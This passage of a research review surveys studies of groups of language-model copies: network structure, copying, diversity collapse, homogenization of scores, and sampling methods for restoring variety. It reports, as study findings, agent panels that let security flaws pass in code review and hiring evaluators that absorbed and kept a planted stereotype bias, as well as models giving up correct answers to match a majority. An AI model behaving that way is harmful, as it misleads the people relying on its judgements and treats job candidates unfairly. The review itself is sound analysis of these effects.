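That may be right, but the measure allows other explanations. A player that returns to its own best cell counts as copying if a neighbour was nearby in the last round, so in a group that has already gathered in one place, nearly every pick counts as copying. The programs' strong correlation is also partly mechanical, because any program that finds the peak worth 100 stays there for the rest of the game, which raises both its payoff and its copying rate.

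In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) looked more directly at what copies choose to imitate. In each of 100 rounds, ten copies chose among 25 options, whose rewards varied randomly around fixed averages. In the social groups, but not the solo groups, a copy could look at another's last choice and reward before choosing. The experiment used only one communication arrangement, so it compares contact with no contact rather than one network with another.

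In 93.2 per cent of comparable cases with gpt-oss-20b, the option one copy took from another had a higher average reward than the best one the copier had found alone. The social groups still earned 20.7 per cent less than the solo groups over the 100 rounds, because they soon stopped trying new options. With two other models, the social groups earned slightly more than the solo groups, by 1.5 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 4.0 per cent for Ministral-3-14B.

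Reasoning about which other copy to imitate also used some of the tokens (pieces of text) available to each copy. The limit was 4,096 tokens per round, and the Qwen copies sometimes reached it before making a choice. They made a choice in 81 per cent of rounds in the social groups and 98 per cent in the solo groups.

Jha and colleagues then forced each copy to explore in 15 per cent of its rounds, when it could not look at others and had to pick an option it had neither tried nor seen. The gpt-oss-20b groups tried more options, but social groups still did not reliably beat solo groups with the same forced exploration. A simple program with a fixed rule for when to look at others did earn more than its solo version, so the task does reward learning from others. Besides more variety, the copies needed a better way to weigh what they saw against what they had found themselves.

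### No advantage for slow networks

Lazer and Friedman's simulation predicts that slower networks do better on harder maps. In the data from He and colleagues, this pattern did not appear for any of the four kinds of player that learned from results (two groups of copies and two programs). The effect of path length did not differ detectably between easy and hard maps (p > 0.40 for every kind of player). In the last round alone, the network had no detectable effect in either direction.

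This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it first seems. By the last round, the two programs averaged 97 to 100 points and the copies that started at random averaged 93 to 97, so a slow network could add very little. The copies with the standard prompt had more room to improve, at 84 to 91 points, but they lacked the varied starting points that a slow network is supposed to preserve. The scoring also rewards speed, as in the human experiment, and no player has to stay stuck on a minor peak. He and colleagues report how often each kind of player found the best region but not how often it did so on each network, which would be a better test of whether slow networks help a group search.

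Copies may also need slower networks than people do. Hemmatian and colleagues, drawing on Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, conclude that groups do best when the network offsets the members' habits, so members who quickly follow the best neighbour should have a slow network. Copies that imitate a neighbour in 86 per cent of rounds seem to be a clear case, if their copying does follow payoffs.

A study of a different search task fits this expectation better. Zomer and De Domenico (2026), in *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents*, had a swarm of language-model agents look for the best value of a mathematical function and compared it with particle swarm optimisation, a standard method in which simple simulated particles move towards the best points that they and their neighbours have found. A single agent made better decisions than a single particle,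 but as a group the agents tended to seek consensus and exploit the patterns they found, and they could settle too early on a poor solution. Changing the network reduced this problem, but the swarm then usually took longer to converge than the particles.

De Domenico adds in *Issue #83* of the newsletter Complexity Thoughts that agents who worked together found the best solution more reliably than isolated agents, but only if their pattern of communication preserved enough diversity. This does not necessarily contradict the Wildcat Wells result, because a network that delays agreement can improve the final solution and still lower the average payoff over fifteen rounds.

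#### Networks that change during the search

An earlier experiment is often cited as evidence that copies benefit from limited contact, although the result depended on how they copied one another. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had six copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo play the game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine items to make new ones. For example, fire and water make steam. Some of the game's 720 items need ingredients from two separate lines of discovery, as in Derex and Boyd's experiment with virtual remedies. In one kind of group, every copy was connected to all the others. In the other, the copies worked in pairs, and members sometimes visited another pair for 50 of the 200 steps.

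The changing groups discovered more items than the fully connected ones when the researchers imposed perfect copying, so that anything one copy made appeared at once in its neighbours' inventories. When the copies had to read about a neighbour's discovery and decide whether to make it themselves, the two kinds of group did not differ. GPT-3.5 was slow to use what it read, and slower still in fully connected groups, where there was more to read. This slowness may have kept the copies from agreeing too soon.

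Nisioti and colleagues also found that one copy playing alone did no better than a player who combined items at random. The copies of gpt-oss-120b in Wildcat Wells searched far better than random players and quickly followed their neighbours. The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to current models, but it does show how much copying matters. Two groups with the same weights and connections can respond differently to a change of network if only one of them copies perfectly.

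#### When members see choices but not payoffs

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tests how the number and arrangement of links between copies of a model affect a group's results. Ten copies of a small Qwen model played six games for 20 rounds each. A link let one copy see what another had done but not what it had earned. In the one game about discovery, groups tended to do better with more links. With the number of links fixed at 40, their arrangement changed the group's result by less than 2 per cent.

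This is a weak test of the theory about slow networks, because in that game, when one copy tried an unknown option, every copy learned the result. The arrangement of the network mattered much more in three games where a copy could gain at the group's expense. When each copy could profit by contributing less to a shared fund, the group did best if no copy saw the others' choices, because the copies imitated low contributions. In all three games, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a single bridge, which did 13 to 33 per cent worse than the best one. A designer who separates copies into clusters to preserve variety should therefore also give them a common goal. The copies in Wildcat Wells had no common goal, because each was prompted to maximise its own payoff.

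### Later contact and better messages

A designer can also keep the network fixed and change when copies see each other's work. Jha and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which groups of five copies wrote advice for themselves on a task that requires following several constraints at once, such as a word limit and a required phrase. Each copy began with the same file of advice. In each of 49 rounds, it could revise its own file or take one from another copy. The researchers ran six groups with gpt-oss-120b and six with GLM-5.3-Flash.

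Copying again reduced the number of independent ideas. By the end, the five files in a gpt-oss-120b group descended from one first revision on average, compared with 4.83 when the copies worked alone. For GLM, the figures were 2.33 and 5. But after accounting for the number of tokens each group used, neither model was clearly more or less accurate when its copies were in contact.

The researchers then gave each copy four chances to look at another copy's file. Some copies had all four in the first ten rounds, and others had one in each quarter of the run. For GLM, final accuracy was 2.42 percentage points higher when the chances were spread out than when they came early, and 3.00 points higher than when copies worked alone. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

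The likely reason is that GLM copies that looked early sometimes found nothing new. About a fifth of the files they took were still the one everyone had started with, compared with only 4 per cent when they looked at intervals. Delay has a different benefit in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, where it protects solutions that are already different. Copies that all start from the same place need time to produce something different before contact is useful. This favours letting copies that propose ways to split a question each develop a plan before reading the others.

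What the copies send each other may matter more than the shape of the network. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) returned to Little Alchemy with groups of ten. A central program had access to every player's items and past attempts, and it selected which attempts to show to each player. An AI model wrote and revised such programs over 200 rounds, keeping a record of how well each one worked. Across five separate runs, the best programs led groups to discover an average of 33 per cent more items than the best of several standard arrangements, which included fixed random networks and visiting pairs.

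To find out why, Colas and colleagues replayed the schedules of the 100 best programs, keeping each message's sender, recipient and time but choosing its contents at random. The average number of discoveries fell from 88 to 67, about the same as with no communication, so timing and connections gave no benefit without the right messages. The successful programs tended to send recent discoveries to players who already had the ingredients to use them. Some also passed on failed attempts to players who might otherwise repeat them.

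Most of this work, including the test with random messages, used simulated players designed to choose as people do. Groups of Gemini 3.0 Flash agents also did 16 per cent better with the new programs, but the researchers did not repeat the random-message test with these agents. It is therefore unclear whether message contents matter as much for copies of a language model, which can ignore a useless message more easily than the simulated players could.

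### From equal players to a task tree

Wildcat Wells has no parent, but in a task tree the parent could keep the sixteen copies from starting in the same place, without any randomness, by giving each a different square of about 25 by 25 cells. It could also pass each child only what that child can use, as Colas and colleagues' central program does. Dividing up a map is much easier than dividing up the possible ways to split a question, because anyone can see how to cut a map into equal parts, but the parent may not know what the possible ways to split the question are.

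A parent also has to judge whether a result from one branch is useful in another. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, worked out how this depends on the problem. In their model, members test candidate answers and learn only whether each one is consistent with the truth. Every candidate that survives branches into b more detailed ones. Shared results rule out wrong candidates elsewhere, so the number of wrong candidates changes each round by a factor of roughly:

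b × (1 − mq)ᵈ

Here d is the number of other members each member communicates with, m is the number of tests each member runs per round, and q is the chance that one shared result rules out a given wrong candidate. Wrong candidates multiply faster than the group can eliminate them if the factor is above 1, while the group gets closer to the answer if it is below 1.

The value of q depends on how the candidates are related. Suppose engineers search for a fault by narrowing it down from a system to a part to a component. Ruling out one component in the brakes gives no information about the steering, so results become less useful to others as the search goes deeper. If the engineers are instead looking for a faulty combination of settings, learning that one setting is harmless lets them discard every combination that relies on it.

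The formula gives these minimum numbers of contacts for a single round with two new candidates per survivor and one test per member. The figures for combining settings are calculated for a pool of 16 possible settings.

| Depth of the search | Narrowing down a branch | Combining settings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 22 | 2 |

Most task trees are closer to the narrowing search, because siblings usually work on different subquestions. Deep in such a tree, a member would need to receive results from a very large number of others before they helped much, which supports the usual practice of keeping siblings apart. The exception is a fact that several branches rely on, such as the city's population in an assessment of its transit system. If a parent finds that the figure is wrong, it should notify every branch that uses it.

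Simple programs that follow fixed rules behaved almost exactly as the formula predicts. Zheng and colleagues then tested groups of 40 language-model agents, using models including GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-6 luna. These groups fitted the theory only partly. The agents followed each other towards the same candidates, pursued strategies that suited themselves, and sometimes failed to pass on their results. In a task tree, software can prevent the last problem by delivering every answer to the parent, but the children can still follow each other if the parent shows them each other's work.

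## Copies of one model in discussion and idea generation

When a copy playing Wildcat Wells follows a neighbour to a better cell, it learns the payoff in the same round. Copies that discuss a research plan, a piece of code or a way to split a question exchange only text, with no payoff to show who is right. A copy can still see how many others agree and how confident they sound, and it often follows this instead. Hemmatian and colleagues describe experiments in which a model gave up a correct answer to match the majority, and telling it to defend its own position sometimes made this worse.

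### What agreement is worth

Following the majority makes sense when the other members' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a copy has no opinion on a yes-or-no question, and two others, each right 70 per cent of the time, both answer yes. If their mistakes are unrelated, the odds of yes are (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. If the two always give the same answer, the second adds nothing and the odds are only about 2.3 to 1. Discussion makes agreement even harder to interpret, because a copy that changes its answer repeats what it has just read, and the next reader may count that as a new opinion.

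*Cognitive Cells* (2026), which proposes a standard unit for building groups of small language models, describes earlier work that separates two ways for such groups to agree. In one, the consensus is a lottery. In the other, the group amplifies a weak bias. A simple model of copying can produce both. Half of N members hold answer A and half hold answer B. At each step, one member's answer replaces that of a randomly chosen member, and someone with answer A is r times as likely to be the source as someone with answer B. The chance that A eventually takes over is:

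1 / (1 + r^(−N/2))

If r is 1, A wins half the time, whether or not it is true. If A is slightly more persuasive and r is 1.1, it wins 68 per cent of the time in a group of 16 and 99 per cent of the time in a group of 100. A large group therefore almost always settles on the answer its members find more convincing, which is often the right one. Hemmatian and colleagues cite simulations in which groups of language models tended to converge on accurate answers, because the models already leaned towards them. But copies of one model all lean the same way, so discussion should entrench any mistake the model leans towards.

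### Fifty groups on the same topic

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with many good answers. Small groups, usually three copies of DeepSeek-V3, discussed a machine learning topic for several rounds, and then one member wrote a research proposal. In each main setting, 50 separate groups discussed each of 20 topics, producing 1,000 proposals. The whole study used more than 10,000 proposals.

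The main measure of variety was the Vendi score. To calculate it for n proposals, the researchers scored the similarity of every pair of embeddings, put the scores in a table, divided them by n and found the table's eigenvalues λᵢ. These add up to 1 and show how evenly the proposals spread over different directions of meaning. The score is:

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score of n proposals is 1 if they are all identical and n if they have nothing in common. For two proposals with a similarity of 0.7, the similarity matrix divided by n has eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, which give a score of about 1.5. Five doctoral students in AI compared sets of proposals without knowing which groups had written them, and the Vendi score matched their majority judgement in 87 per cent of cases.

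The score is therefore a reasonable way to rank sets, but like the effective number that Yang and colleagues calculated, it can be low even when every proposal contains a different idea. Because each group wrote one proposal, the score measures how much the groups differed from each other, not how many ideas the members of one group kept under consideration.

#### Stronger models and authority

Chen and colleagues found that, among models working alone, those with stronger alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) wrote less varied proposals of about the same quality. They also report that when group members played experts from different fields, groups of GPT-5.1 scored 1.66 within a topic, 46 per cent below DeepSeek-V3's 3.09. But elsewhere they report 2.20 for DeepSeek-V3 in those roles, which would make the gap about 24 per cent. When the members played first-year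 doctoral students, GPT-5.1 scored 2.87 and DeepSeek-V3 2.75, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of a stronger model seems to depend a good deal on its instructions.

The next comparison kept DeepSeek-V3 and changed who had authority.

| Roles in the group | Vendi score, all 1,000 proposals | Average score within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.1 | 2.8 |
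| A leader and two collaborators | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Researchers of mixed seniority | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| No distinct roles | 5.6 | 1.7 or 3.1 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.6 | 2.2 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority reduces variety. The student groups had the most varied proposals overall, but the evidence that leaders reduce variety is weaker. Groups with a leader came second when the researchers pooled all the topics. Within a topic, it is unclear how they compare with groups without distinct roles, because different appendices support different scores for the latter. Groups with a leader scored lower if the correct figure is 3.1 and higher if it is 1.7.

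Seniority alone did not reduce variety. In a further test, with 1,000 proposals in each of four settings and equal standing for all three group members, "senior" researchers averaged 3.02 for variety and "junior" ones 2.89. The experts' low score may also be partly due to their prompts, which named the same three fields whatever the topic. The titles of their proposals often repeated words such as "multi-scale", "clinical" and "biological". An AI judge rated a sample of 60 proposals from each kind of group. It gave the experts a slightly higher overall mark than the students, 8.5 against 7.9 out of 10, but rated the students' proposals as easier to carry out.

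#### Group size and connections

As groups grew from three members to seven, the average score within a topic rose from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues divide this score by the number of members and report that the result fell from 1.03 to 0.47, which they interpret as a loss of efficiency. But the score describes fifty proposals from fifty groups, so there is no reason to expect it to grow in proportion to group size. Even if group size had made no difference, the ratio would have fallen to 0.44. The data show only that larger groups' proposals were slightly more varied.

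Chen and colleagues argue that dense communication makes groups settle too early. Discussions that started with blind writing, in which each member writes down ideas before reading anyone else's, had more variety at first than ordinary discussions. Dividing members into subgroups that changed every round kept more criticism going in later turns. However, tests in the appendices that held the roles fixed suggest the opposite. Each figure in this table is an average within-topic score based on 1,000 proposals.

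| Model and roles | Every member sees the whole discussion | Blind writing first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, first-year students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1, experts from different fields | 2.82 | 2.53 |

Full visibility led to more varied proposals in the first and last rows, and the difference in the middle row was not statistically significant.

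One possible explanation, which Chen and colleagues did not test, is that variety within a group can fall while variety between groups rises. Copies that write alone probably start with the model's most typical ideas, so fifty groups that each combine three typical ideas will end up with similar proposals. If the copies take turns and build on each other's remarks, a chance remark at the start can lead one group to ideas the others never reach. The members of that group may agree early, but their proposal will differ more from those of the other groups.

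A designer who wants different plans from separate branches of a task tree needs variety between groups. But a slow network is supposed to preserve variety within a group, and these scores don't measure that.

#### Mixed models

In another appendix, each group had one member running DeepSeek-V3, one running GPT-4o and one running Claude Sonnet 4. There were three sets of roles, and for each set, 25 groups wrote proposals on each of five topics, making 375 proposals in total. The experts' score rose from 2.20 to 2.94, moving them from lowest to highest of the three. The score for groups with a leader rose from 2.29 to 2.62, and the score for student groups fell slightly, from 2.76 to 2.64. The new order is uncertain because the differences among the three types of mixed group were not statistically significant (p = 0.273).

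The apparent fall for student groups is also doubtful, because the mixed groups produced 25 proposals per topic and the original groups 50, and the Vendi score tends to be lower for smaller sets. If every pair had a similarity of 0.8, 50 proposals would score 3.5 and 25 would score 3.0. When Chen and colleagues ran the mixed student groups on all 20 topics with 50 proposals each, the score was 3.40, and it was higher than the single-model score on 19 of the 20 topics. Mixing models therefore seems to make the proposals more varied, including in groups without a leader.

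### Scores that move together

A second kind of task asks members to judge something, and a group can then become more certain without becoming more accurate. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, followed the scores that members gave over five rounds and defined three signs of homogenization:

- Conformity: the variance of the members' scores falls from one round to the next.
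- Polarization: the average score moves closer to one end of the scale.
- Inertia: the average score changes less than it did in the previous round.

Suppose four reviewers rate a program out of 5 three times. They first give it 3, 4, 4 and 5, then 4, 4, 5 and 5, and finally 4, 5, 5 and 5. Their average rises from 4 to 4.5 to 4.75, and the variance falls from 0.5 to about 0.19, so all three signs are present.

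| Task | Material | Who gives scores | What they see between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 280 prompts for security-relevant programs | Four reviewers | A new version of the program that takes their comments into account |
| Hiring | 8,000 résumés | Four evaluators | Each other's assessments |
| Peer review | 1,950 papers submitted to a conference | Three reviewers | A summary of the discussion and the author's reply |

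The researchers used 200 original résumés, each in 40 versions that suggested different genders and ethnicities. In the main runs, all members were copies of one model with different roles, and the researchers repeated each run ten times with different random seeds.

The three signs appeared in all three tasks. The variance usually fell by half or more, the average score moved up to 0.5 points towards an end of the scale, and the last change in the average was at most about a fifth of the first. Polarization was the weakest trend, particularly in hiring.

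These signs alone do not show that anything went wrong, because competent reviewers should also agree more, give higher scores and then stop changing them when a program really improves. The groups did reduce the overall rate of security flaws by up to 50 per cent. The evidence of harm is that reviewers missed some flaws, which became more common over the rounds among programs with an average rating of at least 3. Several of these flaws increased across different models, including one that lets an attacker redirect a user to another website.

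In the hiring task, the researchers instructed one evaluator to follow stereotypes for two rounds, then removed the instruction. The other evaluators picked up the bias and kept it afterwards. In peer review, the gap between the average scores of different research areas widened, and the same areas gained or lost under every model. This could partly reflect real differences in quality that the reviewers noticed late, but that would not explain why the bias persisted in hiring.

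Ganesh and colleagues also report that neither random sampling nor mixed models reduced these risks. Their ten repeats produced different scores and differently written programs, but the same problems appeared and the groups still moved in the same direction. This is good evidence that ordinary random sampling is not enough, though the repeats did not test stronger measures, such as giving each reviewer different evidence.

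The result for mixed models is narrow because each evaluator ran a different model only in the hiring panels. In code and peer review, the models differed by job, so one might write the program while another reviewed it, but all the reviewers in a panel ran the same model. The bias spread in the hiring panels too. This need not conflict with Chen and colleagues' result, since different models can suggest different research projects and still overlook the same security flaw.

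### Irregular and moderately sparse networks

Hemmatian and colleagues argue that the effects of network structure reappear among language models "with striking fidelity". They cite two studies as examples of the trade-off between exploration and exploitation seen in human networks. Both studies found an advantage for networks with some links missing, but neither shows that the reason was the same as in human networks.

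Qian, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, arranged copies of GPT-3.5 in six kinds of network, usually with about four positions. A copy at each position worked on an answer, a program or a text, and another copy on each link criticised the work before passing it on. The average quality over four sets of tasks was:

| Network | Average quality |
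|---|---|
| Random | 0.652 |
| Fully connected | 0.632 |
| Star | 0.627 |
| Chain | 0.608 |
| Tree | 0.602 |
| Layers | 0.563 |

The random networks, made by removing links from a fully connected one, did slightly better than the fully connected network on all four sets and took about half the time. Qian and colleagues suggest that too many links may overload members with text, and that random links can act as shortcuts that reduce the average path length. The second reason cannot explain this result, because a fully connected network already has the shortest possible paths. It also reverses the argument about human networks, which is that slow networks do better because their paths are longer.

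Each link in this system also adds work, because it brings its own critic and several rounds of revision. A comparison between sparse and dense networks is therefore partly a comparison of how much revision they do. Qian and colleagues measured something like exploration by counting the different issues that critics raised in software projects. The count grew from about a dozen in small networks to several dozen in large ones, and they attribute this to the sharp rise in interactions, which gives rare issues more chances to come up. More links therefore produced more exploration here, the opposite of the human trade-off.

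*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the spread of errors more directly. Six copies of GPT-3.5 with different roles answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers made one copy give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, and checked whether the group's answer changed. They also gave one copy the right answer on another 500 questions that the group had got wrong. Their measure of influence gave less weight to copies with many links so that those copies did not dominate it.

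Planted errors had up to 19 per cent less influence in a chain than in a fully connected group, but correct answers had 10.5 per cent more influence in the fully connected group. Accuracy was highest in networks with a number of connections between these two extremes, which blocked many errors but still let correct answers spread.

### Exploration, errors or excess text

These results could follow the same curve as the human trade-off for different reasons. If a sparse network helps by preserving exploration, its members should keep a wider variety of answers for longer, and its advantage should appear late and mainly on hard problems. If it helps by limiting errors, it should also help on a question that one member could answer alone. If it helps by cutting excess text, the advantage should disappear once every member reads the same amount. Brackbill and Centola came close to this last condition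 in an experiment with people. They showed members of both networks four colleagues' models, and the slower network still performed better.

Shen and colleagues' evidence supports the idea that moderate connection limits errors. Qian and colleagues' results are consistent with it reducing excess text, although they did not measure overload separately. Neither study tracked how many different answers a group was considering under fast and slow communication. The review's claim that moderate connection does best is therefore right, but these studies do not show that the mechanism found in humans is the cause.

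Limiting errors also requires some difference between members. A sparse network can contain a mistake that starts with one copy, but it can do nothing about a mistake that every copy makes on its own. Suppose each copy is right on 70 per cent of questions. If the results of two copies are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on 42 per cent of questions. With a correlation of 0.78, the average that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured for copies answering separately, the formula is:

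2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.78) ≈ 9 per cent

One copy can correct or mislead another only on questions they answer differently, so the connections between copies have much less opportunity to change answers. Shen and colleagues avoided this limit by planting a different answer in one copy, so their results probably overstate how much connections matter when nobody plants one.

The largest comparison, *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), cannot settle the question for copies either. It tested 108 groups of three, five or eight members on reasoning, mathematics, chess moves, coding and writing. One underlying factor explained 66.3 per cent of the variation in performance, and the study used it to score each group on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

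The best predictor of a group's score was whether its stronger models had more links. With one set of five different models, groups organised around a central member scored between 87 and 108 after two rounds, depending on which model was at the centre, while the fully connected group scored 97. Copies are all equally strong, so this predictor does not apply to them. Only 32 of the 108 groups consisted of copies, and all 32 were fully connected, so the study did not compare different networks of copies.

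Those 32 groups varied in their number of copies and rounds. Averaged over the eight models, five copies scored about 4 points higher than three, and adding a third round lowered the score by only 0.3 points. The groups chose answers by majority vote or, for code and writing, by picking the answer most similar to the others. Some of the benefit of five copies may therefore come from having more answers to choose from, not from discussion.

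### What passes between parent and child

In the basic design of a task tree, siblings never read each other's work, so they can't persuade each other to give the same answer. Parents and children do exchange text, however, and the parent usually has no payoff it can use to decide which answers to trust.

A parent's framing can shape what its children write, as it did in Chen and colleagues' groups with a leader. The leader opened each round by giving the two collaborators an aspect of the topic to discuss. In a sample of 400 sessions, the collaborators' contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's first message. In student groups, later contributions had a similarity of 0.44 to the first speaker's. The collaborators added about as much new content per turn as the students did, but they rarely proposed a different direction. They opened with phrases such as "Building on"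 in about 61 per cent of sessions with a leader, and with disagreement in fewer than 1 per cent.

For most subquestions, a designer wants children to stick to the question they are given, since an answer to a different question is no use. This becomes a problem when a parent asks several children for independent plans. If it tells all of them that the city probably needs a new tram line, they are likely to all return plans for a tram line. The parent could leave its opinion out of the question without losing anything. In Qian and colleagues' system, members adopted a critic's suggestion 93 per cent of the time, so even a passing suggestion from a parent could have a large effect.

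Siblings can also influence each other through their parent if it questions them more than once. In Ganesh and colleagues' code and peer-review tasks, a central member collected the reviewers' comments and sent an update to all of them, and their scores still converged. A parent that summarises its children's answers and asks them to reconsider would do much the same. If the parent collects each answer once and sends nothing back, the answers stay independent except for what the children share through the model and the wording of the question.

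Influence also runs upwards. Hemmatian and colleagues summarise research on how groups update their beliefs, which found that a consensus tracks the truth only when influence is spread widely enough. A task tree concentrates influence at the top, so one persuasive but wrong answer can affect everything above it. Combining answers may be difficult in itself. Qian and colleagues found that networks did substantially better when work branched out than when the links were reversed and several pieces of work met at one member. A task tree also has to bring answers together, but a parent usually combines answers to different questions, whereas the members of Qian and colleagues' networks merged versions of the same work.

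The evaluators in the hiring experiment also kept a bias after the instruction that caused it was gone. In a task tree, a designer can counter this by starting a fresh copy for every question, with no record of earlier rounds, which isn't possible with a panel of people. This clears the child's context, but the bias may remain in the parent's notes and in the wording of its next subquestion.

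## Attempts to restore variety among copies

A fresh copy carries over no bias from earlier rounds, but it usually starts out the same as every other fresh copy. A designer can try to make the copies behave differently by varying their random draws, prompts, roles or the documents they read. Assigning different documents is the most reliable way to give each copy information the others lack, but copies often fail to share it.

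### Random draws and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, z, software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

The simplest way to vary copies is to run the same prompt several times at a temperature of about 1 and rely on random sampling to produce different outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model samples each token from its unmodified probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

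Random sampling often adds very little variety among copies. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent probability. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent. Models from five other families also gave certain numbers disproportionately often. Newer models show similar patterns. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso when asked for a random city.

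A higher temperature can't repair this. In some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the top answer scored more than 14 above the runner-up, which means odds of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million to one. To get a 70/30 split from a gap of 14, the temperature would have to be:

14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 16.5

The highest setting available was 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

Two runs of the same prompt rarely produce the same long text. At many points in an answer, several words would do equally well, so the wording and the order of the steps soon diverge. But at the few points that decide the conclusion, one option may be much more likely than the others. Repeated runs therefore vary the wording and steps more than the conclusion. The steps sometimes matter, as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, where copies that reasoned before answering had less correlated results. At best, repeated runs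 supply some starting-point diversity, but they add no new facts, methods or prior beliefs.

Raising the temperature also lowers quality. Suppose that, for the next word in a story, a model assigns a probability of 90 per cent to one good word and 1 per cent to each of nine others, and splits the last 1 per cent evenly among 10,000 words that make no sense there. At T = 1.5, the combined probability of the nine alternatives rises from 9 to 18 per cent, but that of the nonsensical words rises from 1 to 43 per cent.

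Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied this problem in 14 models. Software can cut off the least likely words, but good and bad words are mixed far down the ranking, so any cut-off either lets in nonsense or removes good alternatives. These losses multiply over a long text. If a cut-off keeps 90 per cent of the good continuations at each of 20 points, only about 12 per cent of the good texts remain possible. Larger models ranked words only slightly better. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues also found that outputs stayed alike at high temperatures, and that the markers that separate speakers in a chat reduce variety further.

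In Wildcat Wells, by contrast, one sentence asking for a random cell was enough to spread out copies of gpt-oss-120b. The choices don't have to be perfectly uniform, since sixteen copies on a map of 10,201 cells only need to avoid picking the same few cells.

### Several answers in one call

A model that draws badly from a set of answers may still be able to list them. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for all the probabilities in a single call, its average error over five tasks fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The error is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions match. This test was easy because the prompt stated the probabilities. On a harder test, which used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, the error was 0.46 when the model answered as 100 simulated people and 0.22 when it estimated the distribution of answers directly.

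Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) turned this ability into a general method in *Verbalized Sampling*. The user asks the model for, say, five responses and the probability of each. The user can also ask for unusual responses, such as those with a probability below 10 per cent each.

Zhang and colleagues trace the lack of variety to the people whose ratings developers use in training. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, raters tended to find the more predictable one more helpful. Suppose that several answers are equally good. In Zhang and colleagues' model of training, the probability of each answer changes like this:

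trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α / β

Here α is how strongly raters favour typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If γ is 3, a plan that was twice as likely as another becomes eight times as likely. A model asked for one plan then nearly always gives the most likely one, but when it is asked for a set of plans, the most typical reply is a varied set.

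In creative writing, the method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those produced by asking for one at a time. For poems by an open 70-billion-parameter model, the variety score was 45.4 per cent before post-training. After preference training, it was 10.8 per cent when the researchers asked directly and about 30 per cent when they used their prompt. The method lowered quality somewhat in smaller models, while larger models lost less quality and gained more variety.

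Asking for several answers may increase variety more than asking for their probabilities does. On a scale from 1 to 4, human judges rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the two kinds of list on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain list covered 93 per cent of the possibilities and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 78 per cent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92 and 89 per cent.

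Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety was useful. They had two models write 1,000 competition maths problems with each method and trained smaller models on the results. Without this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8 per cent on three maths tests. The average fell to 30.6 per cent after training on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3 per cent with plain lists and 36.1 per cent with lists that included probabilities. The problems in the more varied sets must therefore have differed in more than wording.

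A designer of a task tree could have one copy list eight ways to split a question and let software assign a different one to each branch, so that the model's poor random draws would no longer matter. This would give the branches different starting points, which is all that many of the simulated network effects require. Having every copy write its own list would be less effective, because the lists might largely overlap. Very long lists also tend to be worse. These experiments measured only how varied the answers were, so they don't show whether copies that start from different entries go on to make different mistakes.

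### Random seeds and reworded questions

Another option is to put a different random seed, such as a meaningless number, in each copy's prompt. Jang and colleagues tested something close to this by changing only the spaces, punctuation and opening phrase of a survey question. This raised the effective number of answers from one simulated person by about 0.3 per cent. Changing the question's wording, the order of the options and the position of the person's description raised it by about 50 per cent.

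Telling the model to pick a random number and use it to choose an answer hardly increased variety, because the number it picked wasn't random. A number that software draws should work better if the prompt turns it into an instruction for the copy, such as "develop the third plan on the list."

Rewording and reordering reduced the error on the 100 survey questions from 0.46 to 0.36. On five open-ended tasks with four small models, rewording alone multiplied the effective number of answers by about 2.7, while cosmetic changes raised it by 1 per cent. Some of this variety reflected real differences between people, since the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans moved closer to those in the actual surveys.

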